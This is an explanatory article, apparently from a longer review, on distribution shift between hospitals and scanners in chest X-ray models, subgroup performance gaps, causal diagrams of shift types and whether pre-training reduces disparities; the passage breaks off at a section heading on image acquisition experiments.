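# Distribution shift between hospitals and scanners, and whether pre-training reduces subgroup gaps in medical imaging models

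## Background: images, labels, patient groups and pre-trained models

A medical imaging model takes a scan or photograph of a patient and returns a score for one or more diseases. Developers train it on images that already have a diagnosis, usually from one hospital or a few, and other hospitals then use it on their own patients. A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Such shifts often make a model less accurate, and accuracy may drop mainly for one sex, age group or racial group. Many developers now begin with a network already trained on a very large image collection. They hope this earlier training, called pre-training, will make the finished model more accurate and reduce differences in accuracy between patient groups.

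Suppose a classifier is trained to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays from hospital A, then used at hospital B. Most patients at A stand with their chest against the detector, and the beam enters from behind (the postero-anterior or PA view). Many patients at B cannot stand, so staff bring a mobile machine to the bed and the beam enters from the front (the antero-posterior or AP view). The heart lies near the front of the chest, so in the AP view it is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) describes how a model trained on few AP images predicts cardiomegaly where only the projection has enlarged the heart. Hospital B's patients are also older, and if the oldest are the ones who cannot stand, the false alarms will be concentrated among them. The labels differ too. Software at hospital A counts "possible cardiomegaly"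 in a radiologist's report as disease and software at hospital B does not, so some of the classifier's apparent errors at B are disagreements about the label.

### From image to decision

A classifier of this kind has an encoder, which turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features, and a small final layer, which turns the features into a score between 0 and 1 for each finding. During training, the network repeatedly scores batches of labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after each batch to move the scores towards the labels. The usual penalty for a score p is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. This penalty is much larger for a confident wrong score than for a hesitant one. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) trained networks this way to output a probability for each of 14 predefined observations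 on every chest X-ray.

A model flags an image when its score reaches a threshold, which developers usually choose using images kept out of training. For example, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, set the threshold so that the model flags 80% of the validation images with the finding. The same threshold then applies to every patient, whatever their group or hospital.

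### Measuring performance group by group

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging a patient. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequency of disease, so about half of the patients with a score of 0.5 should have the disease.

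These measures can give conflicting results, as the invented counts here show. Each group has 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, and the model gives only four different scores.

| Score | Group 1, sick | Group 1, healthy | Group 2, sick | Group 2, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The AUROC of group 1 is the fraction of its 10,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the sick patient has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Each of the 60 sick patients at 0.85 outranks 90 healthy patients and ties with 10, which counts as 95 pairs. Each of the 30 at 0.50 adds 75, and each of the 10 at 0.15 adds 30. The total is 5,700 + 2,250 + 300 = 8,250, so the AUROC is 0.825. Group 2 has the same counts one row lower, so its AUROC is also 0.825.

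With a single threshold of 0.50 for everybody, the model flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 40 of the 100 healthy ones in group 1. In group 2, it flags 60 of the 100 sick patients and 10 of the 100 healthy ones. Group 2 has fewer false alarms, but the model misses four times as many of its sick patients, 40 compared with 10.

A subgroup gap is the difference in a performance measure between the best-served and the worst-served group. A gap in AUROC is a ranking gap, which here is zero. A gap in sensitivity or false positive rate at a shared threshold is a threshold gap, which here is 30 percentage points for both rates. Lowering group 2's threshold to 0.15 closes the threshold gap without retraining, because it gives group 2 exactly the rates of group 1. A ranking gap needs a different remedy. Suppose group 2's sick patients instead fell 40, 30 and 30 into its three rows from top to bottom,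 and its healthy patients 30, 30 and 40. Its AUROC would drop to 0.565. A threshold that caught 70 of the sick would also flag 60 of the healthy, and no threshold would match group 1, where 90 of the sick are caught and 40 of the healthy are flagged. Closing that gap would take a better model, or better images and labels.

Calibration is also uneven in the table. Of the 70 patients in group 1 with a score of 0.85, 60 are sick, or 86%. In group 2, 86% of the patients with a score of 0.50 are sick, so the scores understate the risk. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average distance between the scores and the observed share of sick patients, weighted by the number of patients at each score. It is 0.005 for group 1 and 0.26 for group 2. Equal calibration can conflict with equal error rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In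 The Wild*, note that, in theory, a score that is calibrated in every group cannot also have the same average for sick patients across groups and the same average for healthy patients across groups, unless the disease is equally common in all groups or prediction is perfect.

Many chest X-ray models predict "no finding" as well as specific diseases, and a false positive for "no finding" is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. Yang and colleagues therefore measure missed illness by the false positive rate for "no finding" and by the false negative rate (one minus sensitivity) for each disease. Gaps between patient groups can also arise by chance. The best group's value minus the worst group's can never be negative, and with finite numbers of patients it is above zero even when the model serves all groups equally well. A small gap is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of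 how large a gap chance alone would produce, which Lotfinia and colleagues obtain by resampling patients, each with all of their images.

### Five collections of chest X-rays

Much of the research on these gaps uses the same five public datasets.

- MIMIC-CXR comes from emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, describe 377,110 images from 2011 to 2016, with labels that two programs extracted from the radiologists' reports.
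- CheXpert comes from Stanford Hospital in California. Irvin and colleagues collected 224,316 images of 65,240 patients from 2002 to 2017 and wrote a rule-based program to label them from the reports.
- NIH ChestX-ray14 holds 112,120 frontal images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in Bethesda, Maryland. It extends an earlier release for which Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, mined eight disease labels from reports.
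- PadChest holds more than 160,000 images from San Juan Hospital in Alicante, Spain. Physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and Bustos and colleagues trained a neural network to label the rest.
- VinDr-CXR holds 18,000 PA images from two hospitals in Hanoi. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *VinDr-CXR*, had radiologists label the images themselves: three for each training image, and a consensus of five for each test image.

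All five collections include age and sex, but only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert have race. The race data for CheXpert came five years after the images, when *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) released the reports together with race, ethnicity, insurance and other patient data. Among the five, only the Boston and Stanford images can therefore be used to test a model for a race gap, whichever hospital's data it was trained on.

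The patients differ between datasets. Yang and colleagues report that 15.6% of MIMIC-CXR images are of Black patients, compared with 5.4% in CheXpert. People aged 80 or over account for 22.6% of PadChest images and 0.9% of NIH images. Pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, appears in 38.6% of CheXpert images and 5.9% of PadChest images. Pooling data from several hospitals therefore mixes differences between patient groups with differences between hospitals. In the pooled test set of Lotfinia and colleagues, every Hispanic or Latino patient came from Boston, so a gap between that group and the others could partly reflect differences between hospitals.

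Label quality differs too. The CheXpert program marks each finding as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. For consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, 6.8% of studies are positive and 12.8% uncertain, so counting uncertain mentions as disease nearly triples the number of cases. Chambon and colleagues checked the labels against radiologists, using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive labels that are correct. The best labels reached 0.93 against radiologists who read the reports, but no set of labels exceeded 0.44 against radiologists who looked at the images. The image comparison rests on only 154 studies, but the difference is large. A model can therefore match such labels closely and still often disagree with radiologists who look at the images.

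### How to read a causal diagram

Researchers often draw the origin of a dataset as a causal diagram. Each node is a variable, such as the disease, the image, the label or the patient's age, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first causes the second. Leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct effect. In the cardiomegaly example, arrows run from heart disease to the image, from the X-ray view to the image, and from age to both heart disease and the view. Age therefore links the view with the disease, even though neither causes the other. To find the direction between image and label, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest imagining a digital edit of the image and asking whether the label would change. An outline that a radiologist draws around a tumour would change with the pixels, so there the image causes the label.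 A biopsy result would not change, and predicting it from the image is called an anticausal task because the disease causes the image. Labels from radiology reports are harder to place, because the radiologist may also have known the blood test results. A special node represents selection, meaning whatever decides which patients enter the dataset. Selection can create links that do not exist in the population. For example, if a hospital images people only when they are old or ill, the young people in its files will be ill unusually often. Drawing the diagram takes knowledge from outside the dataset, because opposing diagrams can fit the same data equally well, as Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue in *No Fair Lunch*. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) likewise argues that every measure of bias and every method against it rests on causal assumptions.

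### Pre-training and what follows it

Pre-training fits the encoder to a large image collection before the model is trained on the clinical task. Pre-training methods differ mainly in what the network has to predict.

In supervised pre-training, the network learns from labels to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, or to detect findings in a large set of X-rays. The other methods need no diagnostic labels. In contrastive pre-training, a program makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its brightness, and the encoder learns to give the two copies similar features and to give other images different features. The choice of alterations therefore determines which differences the encoder learns to ignore. In masked-image pre-training, the program blanks out parts of an image and the network reconstructs the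 missing pixels. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that blanks out 75% of the image's patches. In self-distillation, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's own. Image-text pre-training matches each image with its caption or radiology report, so the wording of that text shapes the features.

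A foundation model is a large encoder that developers intend to reuse for many tasks. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compare 18 public image encoders, of which nine were trained by self-distillation, seven by image-text training, one on masked images and one on labels. Their training sets vary widely in size and subject. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that RAD-DINO, a radiology encoder, was trained on about 880,000 chest X-rays, while DINOv2, which uses the same kind of training, was trained on some 142 million general images.

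Developers can then build the clinical classifier on the encoder in different ways. With frozen features, they leave the encoder unchanged and fit only a small classifier to its output. RAD-DINO gives 768 numbers per image, so a logistic regression for one finding has 769 parameters to learn. With full fine-tuning, they continue training the encoder itself. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) does this with a network of about 86 million parameters. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning also adapts the encoder, but with a small fraction of the computation. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes it in its benchmark. If a frozen encoder has lost the signs of a disease as it appears in one patient group, a classifier on top cannot recover them, but fine-tuning can if the clinical data include enough such patients.

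Training from scratch, which means starting from random weights, is the natural baseline for judging pre-training, but it is not the only one in use. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, trained networks on the NIH images starting from random weights, from ImageNet weights, and after further pre-training on medical images, then tested them on data from Vietnam, Spain and Stanford. That study used the ImageNet start as its baseline. A result that "pre-training helps" can therefore mean either that any pre-training is better than none, or that pre-training on medical images is better than pre-training on photographs.

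### Three separate questions about disparities

Whether pre-training reduces disparities is really three questions.

Whether a pre-trained model has a smaller subgroup gap than a model trained from scratch may depend on whether we compare ranking gaps or threshold gaps. A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse for one group without improving for the other. For example, if sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% in one group and stays at 60% in another, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10.

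The gap between patient groups can widen even when the worst-served group benefits. If sensitivity rises from 80% to 95% in one group and from 60% to 70% in another, the gap grows from 20 to 25 percentage points, but the model misses fewer sick patients in both groups.

Yang and colleagues found that fairness at the training hospital does not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. Checking whether either improvement holds at a new hospital therefore requires an external test, on a hospital, scanner or country absent from the training data. For a pre-trained model, the training data include the pre-training images. Nine in ten of the chest X-rays on which Lotfinia and colleagues tested RAD-DINO were already in that encoder's pre-training set, so even if those hospitals were new to the classifier, they were not new to the encoder.

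## Causal models of how hospitals differ

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the cause cannot be identified from the drop in accuracy alone. The hospital may use different scanners, treat older patients, see the disease less often, or use stricter criteria to label it. Each cause needs a different fix, and the wrong one can do harm.

### Why "the data look different" is not enough

Suppose a model's raw scores, before it converts them to the range from 0 to 1, are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 in healthy patients and 1.68 in patients with the disease. The model flags every patient who scores above 0.84, halfway between the two means, so its sensitivity is 0.80 and its false positive rate is 0.20. If 30% of patients have the disease, the model flags 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.20, or 38% of all patients.

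At a second hospital the model flags 53% of patients. The disease may be more common there. If 55% of patients have it, and sensitivity is still 0.80 and the false positive rate 0.20, the model flags 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.53. Or 30% could have it, as before, but all the images come from bedside machines that add 0.5 to every score. Sensitivity is then 0.91 and the false positive rate 0.37, and 0.3 × 0.91 + 0.7 × 0.37 is also about 0.53.

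Suppose the hospital wants to flag everyone whose probability of disease is at least 30%. When prevalence is 30%, the right cut-off is 0.84, because sick and healthy patients are equally likely to have that score, so it leaves the probability of disease at 30%. If the staff believe that prevalence has risen to 55%, Bayes' rule lowers the cut-off to 0.22. But if the bedside machines had actually raised the scores, that cut-off would flag 61% of healthy patients. Subtracting 0.5 from every score and keeping the cut-off at 0.84 would have returned the false positive rate to 20%.

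Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, make the same point about real hospitals: correcting for prevalence can badly damage calibration if the images have changed, and harmonising the images does not address a change in prevalence. Their test distinguishes the two kinds of shift without labels from the new hospital. It compares new images with reference images using the model's outputs and the features of a separate encoder trained without labels. If either differs, the test estimates the new prevalence from the outputs, resamples the reference images to match it and compares the features again. If the features no longer differ, prevalence explains the shift. Otherwise the images themselves have changed, and the test compares the outputs again to determine whether prevalence has changed too.

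Detecting these shifts requires comparing both outputs and features. Comparing outputs was better at detecting changed prevalence but missed many changes in the images. With 250 mammography exams from an altered mix of scanners, comparing outputs detected the shift in 25% of trials, while comparing features detected it in at least 80% for every encoder except one with random weights. On chest X-rays, comparing outputs detected a changed proportion of women less than 5% of the time. The full procedure reliably distinguished prevalence changes, image changes and mixtures of the two on X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. However, it does not distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, and because it uses no labels, it cannot detect a change in how a hospital labels.

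### Causal and anticausal tasks

Castro and colleagues first distinguish tasks by the direction of cause between the image X and the label Y. The label causes the image in an anticausal task (Y → X), such as predicting a biopsy result, while the image causes the label in a causal task (X → Y). The same skin photographs can be used for both, because a dermatologist may also grade the lesions "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by eye, and the image then causes the label. A model trained on these grades learns to imitate the dermatologist, including any mistakes. According to Castro and colleagues, the direction also affects whether unlabelled images can help.

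They add a third variable, Z, for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image is an imperfect measurement of Z, and the quality of the measurement depends on the hospital. The probability of any combination of anatomy, image and label then splits into three factors, each of which describes one step in the making of the data:

- In a causal task, P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) × P(Y | X). Patients with certain anatomies arrive, a machine images them, and somebody labels the images.
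- In an anticausal task, P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z). Some patients have the disease, the disease alters their anatomy, and a machine images the result.

Two hospitals can differ in one factor and share the others. Castro and colleagues name five types of shift according to the factor that changes.

| Shift | Task | Factor that changes | Example of a difference between hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
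| Population shift | causal | P(Z) | A research centre scanned mostly older people, and a clinic scans adults of all ages |
| Annotation shift | causal | P(Y \| X) | Senior radiologists outline the tumours at one hospital and trainees at the other |
| Prevalence shift | anticausal | P(Y) | A specialist centre receives far more patients with the disease than a local hospital |
| Manifestation shift | anticausal | P(Z \| Y) | Patients at one hospital seek help later, when the same disease has done more damage |
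| Acquisition shift | either | P(X \| Z) | One hospital has 3-tesla MRI scanners and the other has older 1.5-tesla ones |

### What each shift allows a developer to do

Population shift is the mildest of the five in theory. The relation P(Y | X) between image and label is the same at both hospitals, so a model that has learned it correctly remains valid. In practice, a model may be too simple to fit the relation everywhere, and it will then fit best on the kinds of image that were common in training. Developers can counter this by weighting each training image by p_new(x)/p_old(x), which measures how much more common such images are at the new hospital than at the old one. Weighting cannot help with patients who were absent from the training data, a case called out-of-support shift. For example, a model trained only on adults has no guarantee of working for children. In an anticausal task,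 a difference in patients' age appears instead as a difference in how common the disease is or how it looks.

To correct for a prevalence shift, developers can weight the training cases by p_new(y)/p_old(y) or adjust the scores of a finished model. The adjustment multiplies the predicted odds of disease by the ratio of the new hospital's prevalence odds to the old hospital's. Yang and colleagues report a pleural effusion prevalence of 38.6% in CheXpert (California) and 5.9% in PadChest (Alicante). The prevalence odds are therefore 0.629 and 0.063, a ratio of about 0.10, so a calibrated score of 0.50 in California would become 0.09 in Alicante. This correction is valid only if disease looks the same and is labelled the same way at both hospitals. The two datasets used different labelling software on reports in different languages, so the true correction is uncertain.

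Acquisition shift has the most remedies. Hospitals align scans to a common position and resolution and put their brightness on a common scale. Researchers have also trained encoders to produce features that do not depend on the scanner, and networks to convert one type of scan into another, such as CT into MRI.

The other two shifts are much harder to correct. If two hospitals would label the same image differently, a model that correctly predicts the first hospital's label will get the second's wrong, and Castro and colleagues see no general solution short of recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the images again. A developer also cannot correct a manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance differs between hospitals.

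Several kinds of shift often occur at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a brain tumour model trained on 3-tesla research scans of mostly older patients and then used on 1.5-tesla clinical scans of younger patients. The different scanner changes how the anatomy appears, and the younger patients have different brains and types of tumour.

A mismatch can also arise when a hospital keeps only some patients' images, even if all the patients come from one population. Castro and colleagues show that the effect depends on how the images were selected. If staff discard noisy scans, the result resembles an acquisition shift. If they choose patients by diagnosis, it resembles a prevalence shift, as it does when a developer trains a network on equal numbers of sick and healthy cases. Selection that depends on both the image and the diagnosis creates a false link between them, which developers cannot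 remove without knowing how the selection worked.

Machine learning has older, purely statistical names for such changes. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, use four: covariate shift (P(X) changes), label shift (P(Y) changes), conditional shift (P(X | Y) changes) and concept shift (P(Y | X) changes). They give different scanners as an example of both covariate and conditional shift. In the scheme of Castro and colleagues, a new scanner is an acquisition shift and a disease that looks different in the body is a manifestation shift, although both change P(X | Y). A developer can measure an acquisition shift by imaging the same object on two scanners, but cannot measure a manifestation shift this way.

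### How a patient group becomes tied to the label

The same reasoning applies to patient groups within one dataset. Jones and colleagues divide the image into X_Z, the marks that the disease leaves, and X_A, whatever carries information about the patient's group A, such as skin pigment if the groups are racial or scanner artefacts if they are defined by place. A dataset meets their "no-bias" criterion if, among its patients, X_A adds nothing to the prediction of the label once X_Z is known, so that P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z). A model trained on such data may still perform badly for one group, but the fault then lies in how the developers built it. If the dataset fails the criterion, even a model with no error on its training data will use the group information, because it improves the predictions.

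Jones and colleagues find three ways in which a dataset can break the criterion. In a prevalence disparity, the label is more common in one group. In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different across groups. In an annotation disparity, people or software label similar patients differently depending on their group. These are the prevalence, manifestation and annotation shifts, but between groups instead of hospitals. Any of them can come from a direct cause or from how patients entered the dataset.

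Whether a model should use the resulting information is a separate, partly ethical question. Jones and colleagues call a causal pathway fair if the model should use the information it carries and unfair if the model should ignore it. As a rough guide, they suggest asking whether the pathway would still exist in a hospital free of bias. They give a fair and an unfair medical example for each disparity.

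Alzheimer's disease is more common in old age at any hospital, so a model that predicts outcomes from brain MRI should use signs of age, and a method that hides age from it would make its predictions worse. By contrast, if a model predicts biopsy results from skin photographs and one racial group has poorer access to dermatology clinics, that group's patients in the dataset will be an unrepresentative sample, and skin disease may look rarer or more common in the group than it is. A model trained on these data will over- or underestimate the group's risk wherever access is equal. Collecting more patients from the group, resampling the data or removing racial information from the features can all be sound remedies in this case.

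Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. This causal pathway is fair, and the disease may be harder to detect in one sex with any model, so a performance gap is weak evidence that the model is flawed. An unfair presentation disparity arises in ultrasound if doctors in one region refer patients earlier than doctors in another. The model then learns to associate the artefacts of each region's machines with a stage of disease. Jones and colleagues doubt that any general method can fix this, apart from collecting better data.

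Doctors who diagnose osteoporosis from a CT scan consider the patient's age, so two patients with the same bone features may receive different labels. This can be good practice, and it is acceptable for a model to copy it if the next hospital diagnoses in the same way. Label differences are unfair, however, if they arise because the software that extracts labels from reports makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. Some correction methods rely on a mathematical assumption about how the software corrupts the labels. Jones and colleagues think this assumption will often be hard to justify and suggest relabelling the data under one policy. Until that is done, there are no reliable labels for evaluating the model.

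Whether every pathway is fair also affects the choice of metric. If they all are, the training data resemble the setting where the model will be used, so a metric such as equal sensitivity across groups, measured on similar data, is appropriate. If some are unfair, good results on such data can mislead, and Jones and colleagues favour metrics such as demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group.

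In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker restate the criterion for any data-generating process, without reference to selection, and describe presentation disparities as an entanglement of group and disease features. They also use the criterion to explain why studies of fairness disagree. Some researchers maximise each group's performance on data like the training data. Others assume that the training data contain a false association and test on data without it, and still others demand equal rates regardless of accuracy. Jones and Glocker propose instead that an expert mark each pathway as fair or unfair. The fairest model is the one that performs best on a dataset, possibly an imaginary one, without the unfair pathways. They therefore treat unfairness as a distribution shift between the real training data and that dataset.

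The effect of balancing the data, a popular remedy, depends heavily on the causal pathway. Developers resample or reweight the training set so that the label is equally common in every group. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, prove that this is not equivalent to deleting the unwanted arrow from the diagram. They tested balancing on images of handwritten digits, training a network to tell small numbers from large ones. A band of red or blue noise ran across the top, and in most training images its colour predicted the answer. On test images where the colour was unrelated to the answer, the network was right 72% of the time overall and 38% of the time in its worst group. After balancing, it was right 88% of the time overall and 84% of the time in its worst group.

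The next experiments changed the causal diagram. When a green cross was added as a second shortcut that the balancing did not account for, accuracy was 65% overall and 56% in the worst group. When the noise colour depended on the digit as well as the group, the worst group's accuracy fell to zero, although the training set was just as balanced. Similarly, balancing race against diagnosis in hospital data does not correct for a scanner that is also correlated with the diagnosis. *CIPHER* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for chest X-rays. It traces gaps between groups to four causal pathways and argues that adding synthetic images in bulk is not enough, because each pathway needs its own intervention.

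### A gap without a direct effect of the group

In other cases, a patient's group matters only because it affects which machine takes the image. The earlier model with a threshold of 0.84 has a false positive rate of 0.20 on ordinary images and 0.37 on bedside ones. Suppose staff use the bedside machine for 20% of patients in group A and 60% in group B, and within each group they use it equally often for sick and healthy patients.

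The false positive rate is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.37, or about 0.23, for group A and 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.37, or about 0.30, for group B. Sensitivity is 0.82 for group A and 0.87 for group B. The AUROC is almost the same, 0.878 in group A and 0.876 in group B, so there is a threshold gap with practically no ranking gap. The diagram has arrows from group to machine and from machine to image, but none from group to image, so two healthy patients who use the same machine have the same chance of a false positive, whichever group they belong to.

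A developer who looks only at the groups might set thresholds of 0.96 for group A and 1.17 for group B, which bring both false positive rates to 0.20. But among sick patients who can stand for the X-ray, the model then detects 76% in group A and 70% in group B, even though their images do not differ between the groups. At a hospital that uses the bedside machine for 20% of each group, the original single threshold would produce no gap, while the group thresholds would detect 79% of sick patients in group A and 73% in group B. A separate threshold of 1.34 for bedside images would have given everyone a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 at both hospitals.

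Studies cited by Lotfinia and colleagues give some evidence of this mechanism in practice. Lotter reduced a difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view. Glocker and colleagues resampled test sets to balance race, age and prevalence, which shrank some of the differences in error rates between groups. The make-up of the groups had therefore produced part of the gap.

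In a real hospital, unlike in the example, the type of machine is a clue to disease, because patients who need the bedside machine are often sicker. A model that uses this clue will do better at the training hospital and worse at hospitals where staff follow different rules for using the machine.

### Two explanations for the same labels

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 patients. Their images either show a certain sign, such as a shadow at the base of the lung, or do not. Annotators labelled 30 patients in group A and 20 in group B as sick.

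| Label and image | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sick, sign present | 24 | 16 |
| Labelled sick, sign absent | 6 | 4 |
| Labelled healthy, sign present | 14 | 22 |
| Labelled healthy, sign absent | 56 | 58 |

One explanation is that the labels are right and group B has less disease. In that case, the sign appears in 22 of B's 80 healthy patients (27.5%) and 14 of A's 70 (20%), perhaps because harmless scars are more common in group B. The groups would then have a prevalence disparity and also a difference in the images of healthy patients.

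The other explanation is an annotation disparity, in which 30 patients are sick in each group but the annotators missed a third of the cases in group B. If eight of the ten missed patients have the sign, then 24 of B's 30 sick patients and 14 of its 70 healthy ones have it, exactly as in group A. This explanation fits every number in the table as well as the rival one does. It assumes that healthy people in the two groups look alike, and the table contains no evidence for that, though the explanation may seem simpler because the groups then differ only in their labels.

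The right correction depends on which explanation is true. Among patients with the sign, 24 of 38 in group A (63%) and 16 of 38 in group B (42%) are labeled as having the disease. If a model learns these rates and the hospital follows up everyone with a risk above 50%, every group A patient with the sign gets a follow-up and no group B patient does. If group B really has less disease, 42% is the correct risk, and a method that made the model treat the groups alike would overstate group B's risk. If the annotators missed cases, the true risk is 63% in both groups, and the hospital is overlooking 24 sick people in group B whose images show the sign.

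Fairness metrics do not show whether the labels are right, because they are calculated from the same labels. A simple rule that flags everybody with the sign has a measured false positive rate of 20% in group A and 27.5% in group B. That gap is real if the labels are right, but an artefact of the missed cases if they are wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues note that Bernhardt and colleagues raised this problem for studies of underdiagnosis, where differences in prevalence and label quality make the results hard to interpret.

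### When fairness carries over to a new hospital

To explain why a model that is fair at one hospital may be unfair at the next, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, add the hospital to the causal diagram as a variable, H. An arrow from H to another variable means that this variable's distribution, given its other direct causes, may differ between hospitals. They then list the conditions under which three measures stay the same. In the list, V is the model's input, A is the group, Y is the label, and ⟂ means "is independent of".

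- The error rate among patients with the same inputs carries over if Y ⟂ H | V. A given image must imply the same chance of disease at both hospitals.
- The gap in demographic parity, meaning the difference between groups in the average score or the share flagged, carries over if V ⟂ H | A. Each group's images must have the same distribution at both hospitals.
- The gap in equalised odds, meaning the difference between groups in sensitivity and false positive rate, carries over if V ⟂ H | A, Y. Sick patients in a group must look the same at both hospitals, and so must healthy ones.

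The last two hold because a model's score depends only on its inputs, so if the inputs have the same distribution within a group, or within the sick and the healthy members of a group, the scores do too. The condition on error rates applies only to patients with the same inputs, so a hospital with more ambiguous images can still have a higher error rate overall.

If the new hospital has the same machines and labels but a different proportion of group B patients, nothing changes within a group, so both gaps stay the same. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) proves that if the equalised odds gap is zero at one hospital and only the proportions of the groups change, it is also zero at the other.

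Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 for both groups at two hospitals. At the first hospital, 30% of each group is sick, so the model flags 38% of each. At the second, 60% of group B is sick and group A's rate is still 30%, so the model flags 56% of group B and 38% of group A. The demographic parity gap rises from zero to 18 percentage points, while the gap in equalised odds stays at zero. A new scanner can change both gaps because it changes the images of both sick and healthy patients.

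A compound shift, in which several of these changes happen at once, can break all three conditions. Each condition holds only if certain arrows from H are missing, and a compound shift can add those arrows. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new imaging device. It produces different images, and clinics that buy it may attract different groups of patients, who may be healthier or sicker than before. The effects of several changes can also cancel out in the figures a hospital would monitor. In the earlier example, a hospital that uses the bedside machine for 60% of its patients and has a prevalence of 14% would flag 38% of all its patients, the same share as the original hospital, but its false positive rate would be 0.30 instead of 0.20.

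Most remedies assume that only one thing has changed. Schrouff and colleagues checked existing methods against their diagrams and found that fairness achieved at the first hospital provably carries over mainly when the change is in the patients' demographics. One method keeps only inputs that meet the conditions above. Under a compound shift it may keep none, so the model makes the same prediction for everybody. Training separate corrections for every combination of group and hospital is possible in principle but soon needs too much data. Schrouff and colleagues also designed statistical tests for the arrows from H and found compound shifts in both medical applications they tried.

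### The objection that the diagrams are assumptions

Causal methods depend on a correct causal diagram, and critics doubt that anybody can draw one. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) lists as a drawback that these methods assume a known diagram, although the direct effects among the variables are hard to establish. Vlontzos, Rueckert and Kainz (2022), in *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis*, favour causal methods but do not believe that images alone contain enough information to identify causal links. Records of how the images were produced could help, but they are often missing. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) gives a reason why larger archives will not solve the problem. Whether a hospital images, labels and stores a case depends on things that the archive does not record, such as how ill the patient was and what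 the doctor suspected. Any association in the data therefore mixes biological effects with the effects of how cases were selected and recorded.

Researchers who use these diagrams acknowledge many of their limits. Jones and colleagues point out that opposing diagrams can fit the same data but call for opposite remedies. Schrouff and colleagues (2022) call their diagrams illustrative and warn against medical use without validation. They could not test for changes in unrecorded variables, such as patients' social circumstances. Their tests can also miss a real change if there are too few patients, so a negative result does not prove that a factor is stable.

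Their main reply is that nobody can avoid such assumptions. A developer who balances a dataset, removes racial information from an encoder or reports equal sensitivity as proof of fairness has already assumed which pathways exist and which are unfair. Castro and colleagues add that other researchers can easily recognise and dispute an assumption drawn in a diagram, though they admit that finding the right assumptions is the hard part. The 2025 primer prefers assumptions that are "explicit and falsifiable" to methods that fail silently.

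The reply is convincing against anyone who believes that a purely statistical method is neutral, but it does not make a particular diagram true, and diagrams are "falsifiable" only in part. Some imply independences that a dataset can contradict, for example that patients who use the same machine have the same false positive rate in both groups. Choosing between diagrams that fit the data equally well requires evidence from outside the dataset. For the two explanations of group B's labels, that evidence may be easy to get. If the annotators missed a third of the cases, 10 of the 80 patients labelled healthy are sick. A hospital that gave an accurate second test, such as a CT scan, to a random 40 of the 80 would expect to find about five of them, and would be very unlikely to find none.

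## Controlled experiments on image acquisition and on labels

Hospital records often fit several causal explanations for a gap between groups, so some researchers run controlled experiments. They degrade the images, mislabel some patients or alter the mix of groups, keep the rest fixed, and measure how the model's errors change. They then know what caused any new gap, but not whether real hospitals differ in the way the experiment imitates.

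### Changing how the image is made

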